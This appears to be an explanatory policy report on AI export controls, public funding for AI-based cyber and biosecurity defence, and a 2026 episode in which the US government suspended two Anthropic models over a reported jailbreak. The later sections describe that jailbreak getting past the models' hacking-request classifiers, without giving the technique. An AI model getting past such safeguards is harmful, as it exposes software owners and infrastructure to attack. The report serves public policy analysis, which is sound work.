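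People still disagree about how much of the loss the controls caused. Demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2001, and European manufacturers were already improving. The case is also a better warning about chipmaking tools than about AI chips. Satellite buyers could immediately turn to experienced European companies, just as Chinese chipmakers can still buy many tools from the Netherlands and Japan. But no allied company sells a replacement for Nvidia's best chips that is beyond the reach of US export law.

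### What would have happened without the controls?

The time that controls have bought is the difference between two gaps:

time bought = gap with controls − gap without controls

Testers can measure the present gap between American and Chinese developers, but not the gap that would exist without chip controls. If Chinese developers would have drawn level without the controls, the controls account for the whole four to eight months. If they would have been five months behind anyway, the controls have delayed them by three months at most, and perhaps not at all. If they would have overtaken the Americans, the controls have delayed them by more than the present gap.

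China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch, so they would have had less to spend on chips even in an open market. But TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and that the constraint on its AI development is a shortage of chips. With free access to chips, Chinese companies might have built larger data centres than American companies have.

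Comparing the gap before and after October 2022 does not settle the question either. ChatGPT appeared a month later, investment in American AI companies soared, and BIS kept changing its rules. Because chips could be smuggled or rented, no Chinese developer faced the full controls. A weak effect could therefore mean that chips matter little, or that too many got through.

Estimates of the gap in months between the best models also leave out how many copies each country can run. Two countries may have equally good models, but the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, for example to search for software flaws or do research. Chip controls may do more to limit how widely China can use AI than to delay its best model.

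### Do falling costs make every lead short?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will approach the performance of the leaders, however fast the leaders spend. They start from a formula for a model's average error in predicting text, or loss *L*, given the number of calculations *C* used in training:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

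The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can lower. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes only about 30 percent of the error above that floor, so the returns diminish.

The paper assumes that each year the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing, and that better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The effective computing available to a developer with a fixed budget therefore grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year. A leading developer also raises its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective computing grows by a factor of 14. If both start with the same budget, the gap between them grows for a little over three years, then shrinks because there is less error left to remove. With an older formula, in which extra computing helps less, the gap grows for about ten years before it shrinks.

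The argument's first claim, that any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheap, is much stronger than its second. At the paper's rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.7 million in three years and $108,000 in five. Using a model gets cheaper even faster. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A government that discovers a dangerous capability in the most advanced models should therefore expect it to spread within a few years, whatever happens to chip exports.

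The second claim is that the gap between leaders and followers will shrink, but even on the paper's main assumptions this takes a long time. At its widest, the gap is about 24 percent of the error above the floor at the start, and it is still about 10 percent after ten years. China's AI companies should catch up sooner than the small developer in the model because they also increase their spending.

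Gundlach and colleagues compared cheap models with the best ones on a general knowledge test and found some support for convergence. Part of the convergence may come from the test, since the best models have few questions left to get right. They also compared small models with large ones, using size as a rough guide to training cost, but the results were inconclusive.

They are also unsure whether the argument holds for newer methods, which train models through trial and error or on other models' output. These methods go beyond imitating a fixed body of human text, so the returns may not diminish in the same way. And in a contest such as hacking, a small advantage in ability may decide who wins.

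## Can public money change which capabilities come first?

Public money can make a capability arrive sooner when companies neglect it and a funder can specify exactly what to build. It has much less influence on what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build into their general-purpose models, because those companies and their investors spend far more than the government. In cybersecurity, general-purpose models already find many software flaws, so public money is now probably more useful for getting fixes installed than for inventing new tools.

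### What each kind of spending does

A grant pays researchers before they have a result, which helps when nobody would buy the result. But IFP reports that researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and that the scientists who lead projects spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. The usual grant also goes to an individual university researcher, who seldom has the computers or engineers that a large AI project needs.

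Some agencies can avoid part of the delay through Other Transactions Authority, a legal power to sign agreements outside most of the rules for contracts and grants. It also helps them work with companies that refuse the government's standard terms on accounting and inventions. IFP wants the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF to use it for quick grants and for funding whole institutions, and cites the non-profit Arc Institute as an example to follow. In 2025 Arc released Evo 2, a biology model that can identify disease-causing mutations in human genes and design simple genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data because such a model might help someone design a virus.

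A prize helps when a funder can describe the result it wants but doesn't know who can produce it. Because the funder pays only for success, it needs a fair test, and competitors need some other income while they work.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that is not yet available, or not yet made in large enough quantities. It removes the risk that a company develops something useful and then finds no buyer. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had nearly finished developing those vaccines, so the case is better evidence that such promises increase production than that they speed up invention.

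Public compute helps researchers who have an idea but can't afford the chips to test it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration noted that large-scale compute often requires a long contract that most academics and many start-ups can't afford. It recommended building on the National AI Research Resource, an NSF pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. An agency that allocates compute project by project can also favour defensive work.

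Releasing datasets helps when a model has too few examples to learn from. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Governments had paid for much of the laboratory work that determined those structures. AI became useful in protein science early partly because this data existed, although nobody had begun collecting it for that purpose.

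Government procurement gives a new product a large first customer. It is most useful after the research is finished, when a safer product exists but buyers are slow to switch.

### How small is public money beside private spending?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results. That is about $2 billion a day, or the cost of a $100 million programme about every 72 minutes.

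The comparison is misleading because capital spending pays mostly for chips, buildings and power equipment, not research. Much of this infrastructure serves existing customers, and Amazon's spending also covers warehouses. It is more useful to compare public funding with what is already spent on the same work. Alpha-Omega, a project that improves the security of open-source software (code that anyone may read, use and change), has historically received funding in the low millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Operation Patchlight* (2025). An extra $100 million would transform that work but make almost no difference to the training of frontier models.

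Federal AI research budgets are also small. Civilian agencies requested about $1.9 billion for core AI research in fiscal year 2024, less than the four companies plan to spend in one day. That figure excludes the Defense Department and projects in which AI is only one part. Among individual programmes, IFP lists $100 million that the NSF announced for its AI research institutes in July 2025 and $68 million that the Department of Energy announced in September 2024 for AI in science.

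For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57 percent while keeping its AI research funding at about $655 million. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before. Even when AI funding is protected, cuts to other research can delay the AI capabilities that need its data. AlphaFold, for example, depended on decades of laboratory biology.

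The main new federal programme is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The department is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated equipment so that researchers can use AI to plan and run experiments. On 8 October 2026, it announced $159 million in second-phase project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

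The Genesis Mission provides compute and data that many scientists could not otherwise get. But the executive order behind it names broad fields, such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and does not identify which capabilities companies neglect or which defences should come first. The mission is therefore mostly an attempt to speed up science, and it steers AI development only incidentally.

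### Can AI rewrite or repair old software?

Many old programs are written in C or C++, which let a program read or change memory it should not touch. An attacker might send a message longer than the space reserved for it, so that the extra text overwrites neighbouring data or inserts commands. Memory errors like this account for an estimated 70 percent of the security flaws in C and C++ code. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, turns source code into a program the machine can run and rejects most code that could cause such errors.

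In the Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust before 2030. A new non-profit would do the work in four steps:

1. Choose important libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. Good candidates have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation.
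2. Have AI translate each library and tidy up its structure.
3. Check that the old and new versions behave the same way, using automated tests and human reviewers.
4. Help the library's maintainers and users switch.

The project would cost about $100 million over five years. The government would pay $50–75 million, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would pay about 30 to 40 percent of the total.

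Bradley and Sastry estimate that it would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. The average cost per flaw is then:

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To reach $2 billion, the code must contain roughly one flaw per thousand lines, or 100,000 in all, of which 70 percent are memory errors:

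100,000 × 0.7 × $27,000 ≈ $1.9 billion

This estimate assumes that everyone adopts the new code and that the translation adds no new flaws. Even a tenth of the estimated savings would be about $190 million, which is more than the cost. A more serious uncertainty is how much of the rewriting would happen anyway as AI improves.

The essay also cites Android, where memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of security flaws in six years. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of translating old code.

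The government has funded research on code translation rather than the Great Refactor itself. DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, a programme to automate most of the translation of C into Rust. Its manager, Dan Wallach, said that chatbots' translations were often very good, "but not always". According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), a team from four universities received $5 million from TRACTOR to combine language models with mathematical methods for checking the result. A daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article lists finding the $100 million among the Great Refactor's remaining challenges.

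#### Operation Patchlight

Miles Brundage's proposal, Operation Patchlight, would repair existing code instead of replacing it. It would cost $2.4 billion over three years, including $1.4 billion to find and fix flaws in open-source software. That part of the budget would grow from $100 million in the rest of 2025 to $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The money would buy AI services and pay people to check the results and contact maintainers.

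The other $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for the people who run computer systems at hospitals, power plants and other critical infrastructure. AI companies would also provide free or cheap AI worth at least $1 billion a year for five years. Brundage suggests faster approval for data centres as a possible reward.

Hospitals illustrate why AI needs to help fix flaws as well as find them. According to figures Brundage cites, 53 percent of medical equipment in American hospitals contains critical flaws, and hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical updates. An AI system that only finds more flaws would add to the repairs waiting for overworked staff. The tools Brundage proposes would help staff test a repair, adapt other software to it and write the documentation.

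#### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition launched in 2023, had already started to test whether AI could do the first half of this work. The final was held in August 2025. The organisers hid flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system had to find them, show that they were real and write repairs that left the program working, all without human help.

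DARPA dealt with the usual weakness of prizes by paying competitors along the way. Seven small companies got $1 million each to take part, seven semi-finalists got $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final shared $8.5 million, for a total of $29.5 million.

The finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws the organisers had not planted and supplied repairs for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. The finalists agreed to publish their systems so others could use them.

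The competition cost little and produced working tools, along with evidence of what they could do. But the teams built their systems around commercial language models, which shows how much public projects depend on private ones. The competition did not test whether a hospital could install a repair on an old machine without disrupting care.

#### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for developers of AI that finds software flaws. It did not create any new security grants. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and this one applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

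The order also required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the government launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. According to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, it coordinates work to find flaws, verify reported ones and repair them, and participation is voluntary. It resembles the first half of Patchlight but doesn't have Patchlight's $1.4 billion. A clearinghouse can stop companies from searching the same code, but it doesn't pay volunteers to write repairs.

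DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* that Project Lifeline 250 would give South Carolina hospitals free cybersecurity assistance, with industry support. The project is much narrower than Patchlight, which would fund tools for critical infrastructure nationwide.

#### Do defensive tools arrive anyway?

AI companies will keep making their models better at programming, and so at repairing flaws, because customers pay for that. A government may therefore have little reason to fund special tools. Bradley and Sastry partly agree. They expect general models to solve some translation problems by default, and they advise against spending heavily to work around current models' weaknesses.

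The objection is persuasive for the tools but much less so for their use. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give defenders access to their models, but Lawfare, a national security publication, finds no concrete strategy in either for helping the organisations that need it most. Aspen Digital criticises the government for prioritising restrictions on models over assistance to critical infrastructure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that Congress fund security work for open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities.

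If the government funded another model to find software flaws, it would probably duplicate commercial work. Funding maintainers and hospital technicians would remove a shortage that better models don't fix.

### Could public data reveal a new epidemic?

Simon Grimm's plan for the Institute for Progress would have the government spend up to $100 million a year on detecting new germs. An ordinary PCR test detects the genes of one known germ. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a germ that nobody was looking for.

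Laboratories would produce billions of genetic fragments a day. An AI system trained on months of earlier samples could flag unusual fragments, and another could predict the shape of the protein that a suspicious fragment encodes. If the protein resembled the one that influenza viruses use to infect cells, a human expert would investigate.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would get $80 million of the money to collect and sequence samples:

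| Samples | Cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Detect a new respiratory germ before it infects 0.015% of air travellers |
| Wastewater from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | Detect a new germ before it infects 0.04% of travellers |
| Patients' samples that tested negative for known germs | $26 million | Quickly detect germs that cause illness soon after infection |

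The detection figures come from simulations and government cost estimates, so the real system might do worse. The plan also depends on sharing the results. The CDC would publish the data within 24 hours, after removing human genetic material, so that companies and researchers could build their own detection tools. Grimm compares this with weather radar, where the government paid for the equipment and published readings that private forecasters built on.

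Congress has moved slowly. The CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* has no separate line for Biothreat Radar, the detection system that Grimm wanted to build on. Funding for the CDC's programme for analysing germs' genes rose from $40 million to $43 million, while funding for data integration and outbreak forecasting fell from $55 million to $30 million.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested money to develop Biothreat Radar, and the CDC's budget request includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. R&D World reports that a House committee voted 34 to 28 to fund it. But federal support for genomic surveillance had fallen to about $155 million in 2026, and the administration requested only $70 million for 2027, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). The government could therefore lose much of the surveillance network around the new detection system.

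Wastewater testing has the same problem. According to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, the government spent more than $500 million of Covid relief money on it between 2021 and 2024, but Congress had not provided regular funding. Interruptions would especially harm AI detection, because a model needs a long, continuous record of normal samples to recognise an abnormal one.

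Of the three projects, this one has the strongest case that general AI progress won't be enough, because no model, however good, can detect a virus in samples that nobody has collected. Companies also have little reason to collect the samples and give the data away.

### What did the money change in the past?

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. IFP credits it with helping to prevent broad patents on raw gene sequences, although the NIH itself applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments in the early 1990s before abandoning the attempt. In 1996 the project's scientists agreed to publish new sequences within a day.

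Celera, a private competitor of the publicly funded Human Genome Project, restricted the use of its gene sequences until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent. Without public money, Celera might still have sequenced the genome, perhaps sooner than a university could have, but fewer people would have been free to build on it.

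The project also spent about 5 percent of its resources on legal, ethical and social questions. IFP says this research helped secure rules against genetic discrimination in health insurance.

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, supported six Covid vaccines based on three technologies. The government paid for some of the trials, and it ordered doses and financed production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A company normally waits for trial results before making a product on a large scale, because it would lose what it had spent on production if the product failed. The government took over much of that risk, so companies could run trials and prepare production at the same time.

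Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed for its vaccine with BioNTech, the first mRNA vaccine to be fully approved, though IFP credits the programme with accelerating it. The government instead ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The programme did more for Moderna, whose trials and production it helped to finance. Moderna had also received a DARPA award of up to $25 million in 2013, long before it had a product to sell. That smaller, earlier award is a closer model for the Launch Sequence than the billions spent during the epidemic.

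Both programmes had a clear endpoint (a complete DNA sequence for one, a vaccine that prevented disease in trials for the other), and the government was a dominant funder or customer. A general-purpose AI model has no such endpoint, and its developers have many other customers. More importantly, a Covid vaccine has almost no offensive use, unlike a model that is good at programming.

The Great Refactor and metagenomic surveillance resemble the precedents more than frontier models do, because a funder can define the work and measure the result. But the Great Refactor's code would be harder to get into use than Warp Speed's vaccines, which the government could buy and ship to clinics, because nobody can order thousands of independent developers to replace a familiar library with a Rust version. Bradley and Sastry therefore want federal procurement rules to favour memory-safe software, which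 would give suppliers a reason to switch.

### Will officials choose well?

Officials can back the wrong technology, a risk Warp Speed limited by supporting several vaccines. Political leaders can also abandon a good technology. That risk became clear in August 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. IFP published its case for adaptable vaccines the same month.

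Grants across the government face similar pressure. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that a member of Congress asked the budget director, Russell Vought, at a House hearing about a tool that would flag grants at odds with the president's agenda. Vought said his office was working on technology, including AI, to get a broader view of federal spending. He added that agency officials would still make the decisions, and that every administration aligns spending with its own goals. The Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending, claims to have terminated well over 15,000 grants.

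Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but a five-year software project or a disease surveillance network loses much of its value if funding stops halfway. Private donors can partly protect such projects. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published *The Launch Sequence*, invites further proposals on the publication's web page and offers to connect successful applicants with philanthropic funders. Donors could pay for a trial of the Great Refactor, but they are less likely to fund disease surveillance indefinitely.

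The choice of funding tool also affects how much officials need to know. To award a grant, officials must judge in advance who will succeed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they had to choose a problem and design a test, and the competitors' results determined who won. This makes favouritism harder, though officials could still choose a problem that companies were about to solve anyway.

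## Can the government cut off access to a running model?

In June 2026, the US government took two frontier models offline worldwide in less than five hours. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether using a model over a network is an export.

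### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

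Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff, apart from permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

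The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Commerce had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

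Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. He also restored access for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could decide who received it.

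Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a post quoted in NewKerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks said Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he found it hard to understand how the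 company could call a jailbreak of it minor.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and said that recalling a model after every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

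On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact missing from its first statement. The company said all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had the most to gain from these tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

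The two sides were partly talking about different risks. Anthropic measured what this one jailbreak could extract, while the administration worried that another might unlock the much stronger abilities the safeguards were meant to block. That worry was reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show anyone using Fable 5 to reach hacking abilities that only Mythos had.

Anthropic eventually did what Sacks had asked. It trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The gain in security is doubtful, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests.

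Much of the reporting on the days before the letter relies on unnamed sources. The fullest accounts are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Amazon researchers wrote the report about the jailbreak | Anthropic, publicly |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
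| At least five other companies also called officials | Unnamed people, in Axios |
| Officials spent hours early on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official, in Axios |
| The government called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes, without explaining the threat | An unnamed person at Anthropic, in Axios |
| The National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out | *The Washington Post*, as cited by Herrera and Nolan |

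Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

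Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how a risk from those countries justifies a licence requirement for Canadians.

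BIS usually sends is-informed letters about sales to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed ECRA's requirements for interagency review and public notice before treating the models as emerging technology. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that the letter did not need one.

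Whatever provision it uses, the government must also identify something that Anthropic exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

| What the government controls | Does this stop ordinary users abroad? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, because users never receive them | It cuts off foreign researchers on the developer's staff |
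| Dangerous outputs | Only when an answer contains controlled information | It does not justify a ban on all use |
| Any use of the model | Yes | BIS had long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

#### The weights

Sending someone a file of weights is the clearest case of exporting a model. The AI Diffusion Rule created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for this, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 calculations or more.

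This control, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations when Lutnick sent his letter in June 2026, because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but had not rescinded it. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both say the Trump administration had already rescinded the rule. WilmerHale instead describes the November 2026 chip rule, which removed the control, as the formal rescission.

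Enforcing ECCN 4E091 would have done little to stop foreign customers from using Fable 5. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who handle the weights, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging technology controls from the deemed export rule because of the harm to American business.

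#### The outputs

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote attack software for a customer abroad, its answer might therefore be a controlled export, even though the model's weights had not moved.

But most answers contain nothing of the kind. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers might help someone make.

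#### Any use of the model

BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that they could offer cloud computing to foreigners without an export licence. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Someone who sends Fable 5 a question likewise receives an answer but not the weights or source code.

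BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that possible access to controlled technology does not count as a deemed export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this makes it a stretch to treat every conversation with a model as a release of the model.

The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities from its answers alone. But engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. Distillation would better justify cutting off a customer caught copying the model than cutting off every foreign user.

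The main alternative was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, the law exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers fall under that exemption.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority under ECRA to control remote access to American technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought a new law was necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over a network.

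BIS had asked Congress to pass the bill. That request weakens Commerce's later claim that it already had the authority, though courts usually give little weight to unenacted bills. The bill was not law when BIS issued its chip rule in November, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless enacted first.

In the November rule, BIS makes a similar claim about the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, even though they never receive the chips. Its legal argument is better here than it was for Fable 5, because somebody exported the chips and BIS has long restricted how foreign buyers may use exported goods. A model's weights, by contrast, can stay in an American data centre while people use the model worldwide.

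The rule also lets BIS impose further chip licence requirements by letter, so BIS could use the method of June 2026 against a cloud company. But the rule doesn't restrict foreign use of models, and with ECCN 4E091 gone, BIS has no published control written specifically for frontier models. To cut off access to one quickly, it would probably have to send another letter.

### Does free speech protect a model?

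In the 1990s, some programmers argued that export licences for encryption software violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1995, the cryptographer Adam Back printed encryption code on a T-shirt with a warning that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the country. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that Moussouris suggested a similar shirt for opponents of the Fable order.

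Courts reached different conclusions about encryption code:

- In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court in Washington let the government restrict a disk of encryption programs, even though anyone could export the same programs in a printed book.
- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel in California ruled that source code can be speech. It struck down the licence requirement because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The full court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened.
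- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court in Ohio agreed that source code is protected speech. But it said courts must also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

These cases are only partly relevant to Fable 5. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish programs that people could read, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret, and nobody could learn much from reading them. The judges in *Bernstein* did not decide whether even object code is speech.

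A First Amendment claim based on the model's answers would be stronger. Americans have a right to receive information, even from foreign speakers who have no First Amendment rights themselves. Foreign nationals living in the United States also have free speech rights. The government could reply that it was restricting a hacking tool rather than opinions. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model's output.

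Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Its weakest part is probably the claim that using a model remotely counts as an export. A judge who rejected that claim could overturn the order without deciding whether a model's answers are speech.

### Did the order steer access well?

The order stopped access quickly because an American company controlled the only copies of the weights and was willing to obey. McGuire thought the administration's reasoning would also rule out an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, but a letter from BIS could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one.

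The order was much worse at separating attackers from defenders. Its terms allowed American criminals to use the models but excluded a Canadian hospital's security staff. In practice, Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it had to cut off Americans too. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality information. That could make a future order more selective, but customers would have to give up some privacy.

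About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order because it took the best tools away from defenders. They also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which weakens their first point, since defenders could have used other models. The loss was probably more serious for the partners who had been using Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at this work than any other model.

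#### In defence of the order

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes an export lawyer's case for acting first and settling the technical questions later, because a successful attack on a power grid could not be undone, while Anthropic could restore access to a model after 18 days. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official gave the further reason that the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own systems. IFP's proposal for an adaptation buffer relies on the same idea.

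The order also gave the government bargaining power. By the end of June, Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government research.

But a pause is only useful if defenders can work during it. The 26 June list included government agencies, which suggests that some of them had lost access to Mythos 5 while they were supposed to be strengthening their systems.

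#### The case against it

The government restricted only Anthropic's models over behaviour that, according to Anthropic, many other models could reproduce. An unnamed official told Axios that the others did not reach the level of Mythos. If so, the government was objecting to how capable the model was, and it could have raised that objection before the launch. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

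Commerce also did not publish a standard for other developers to follow. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the technical features that worry it under a temporary classification, 0Y521, so that every company would know the threshold. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. This warning may make developers more cooperative, but it doesn't specify which capabilities they should hold back. It may also discourage their customers from reporting a jailbreak, because the government might respond by shutting down a model they depend on.

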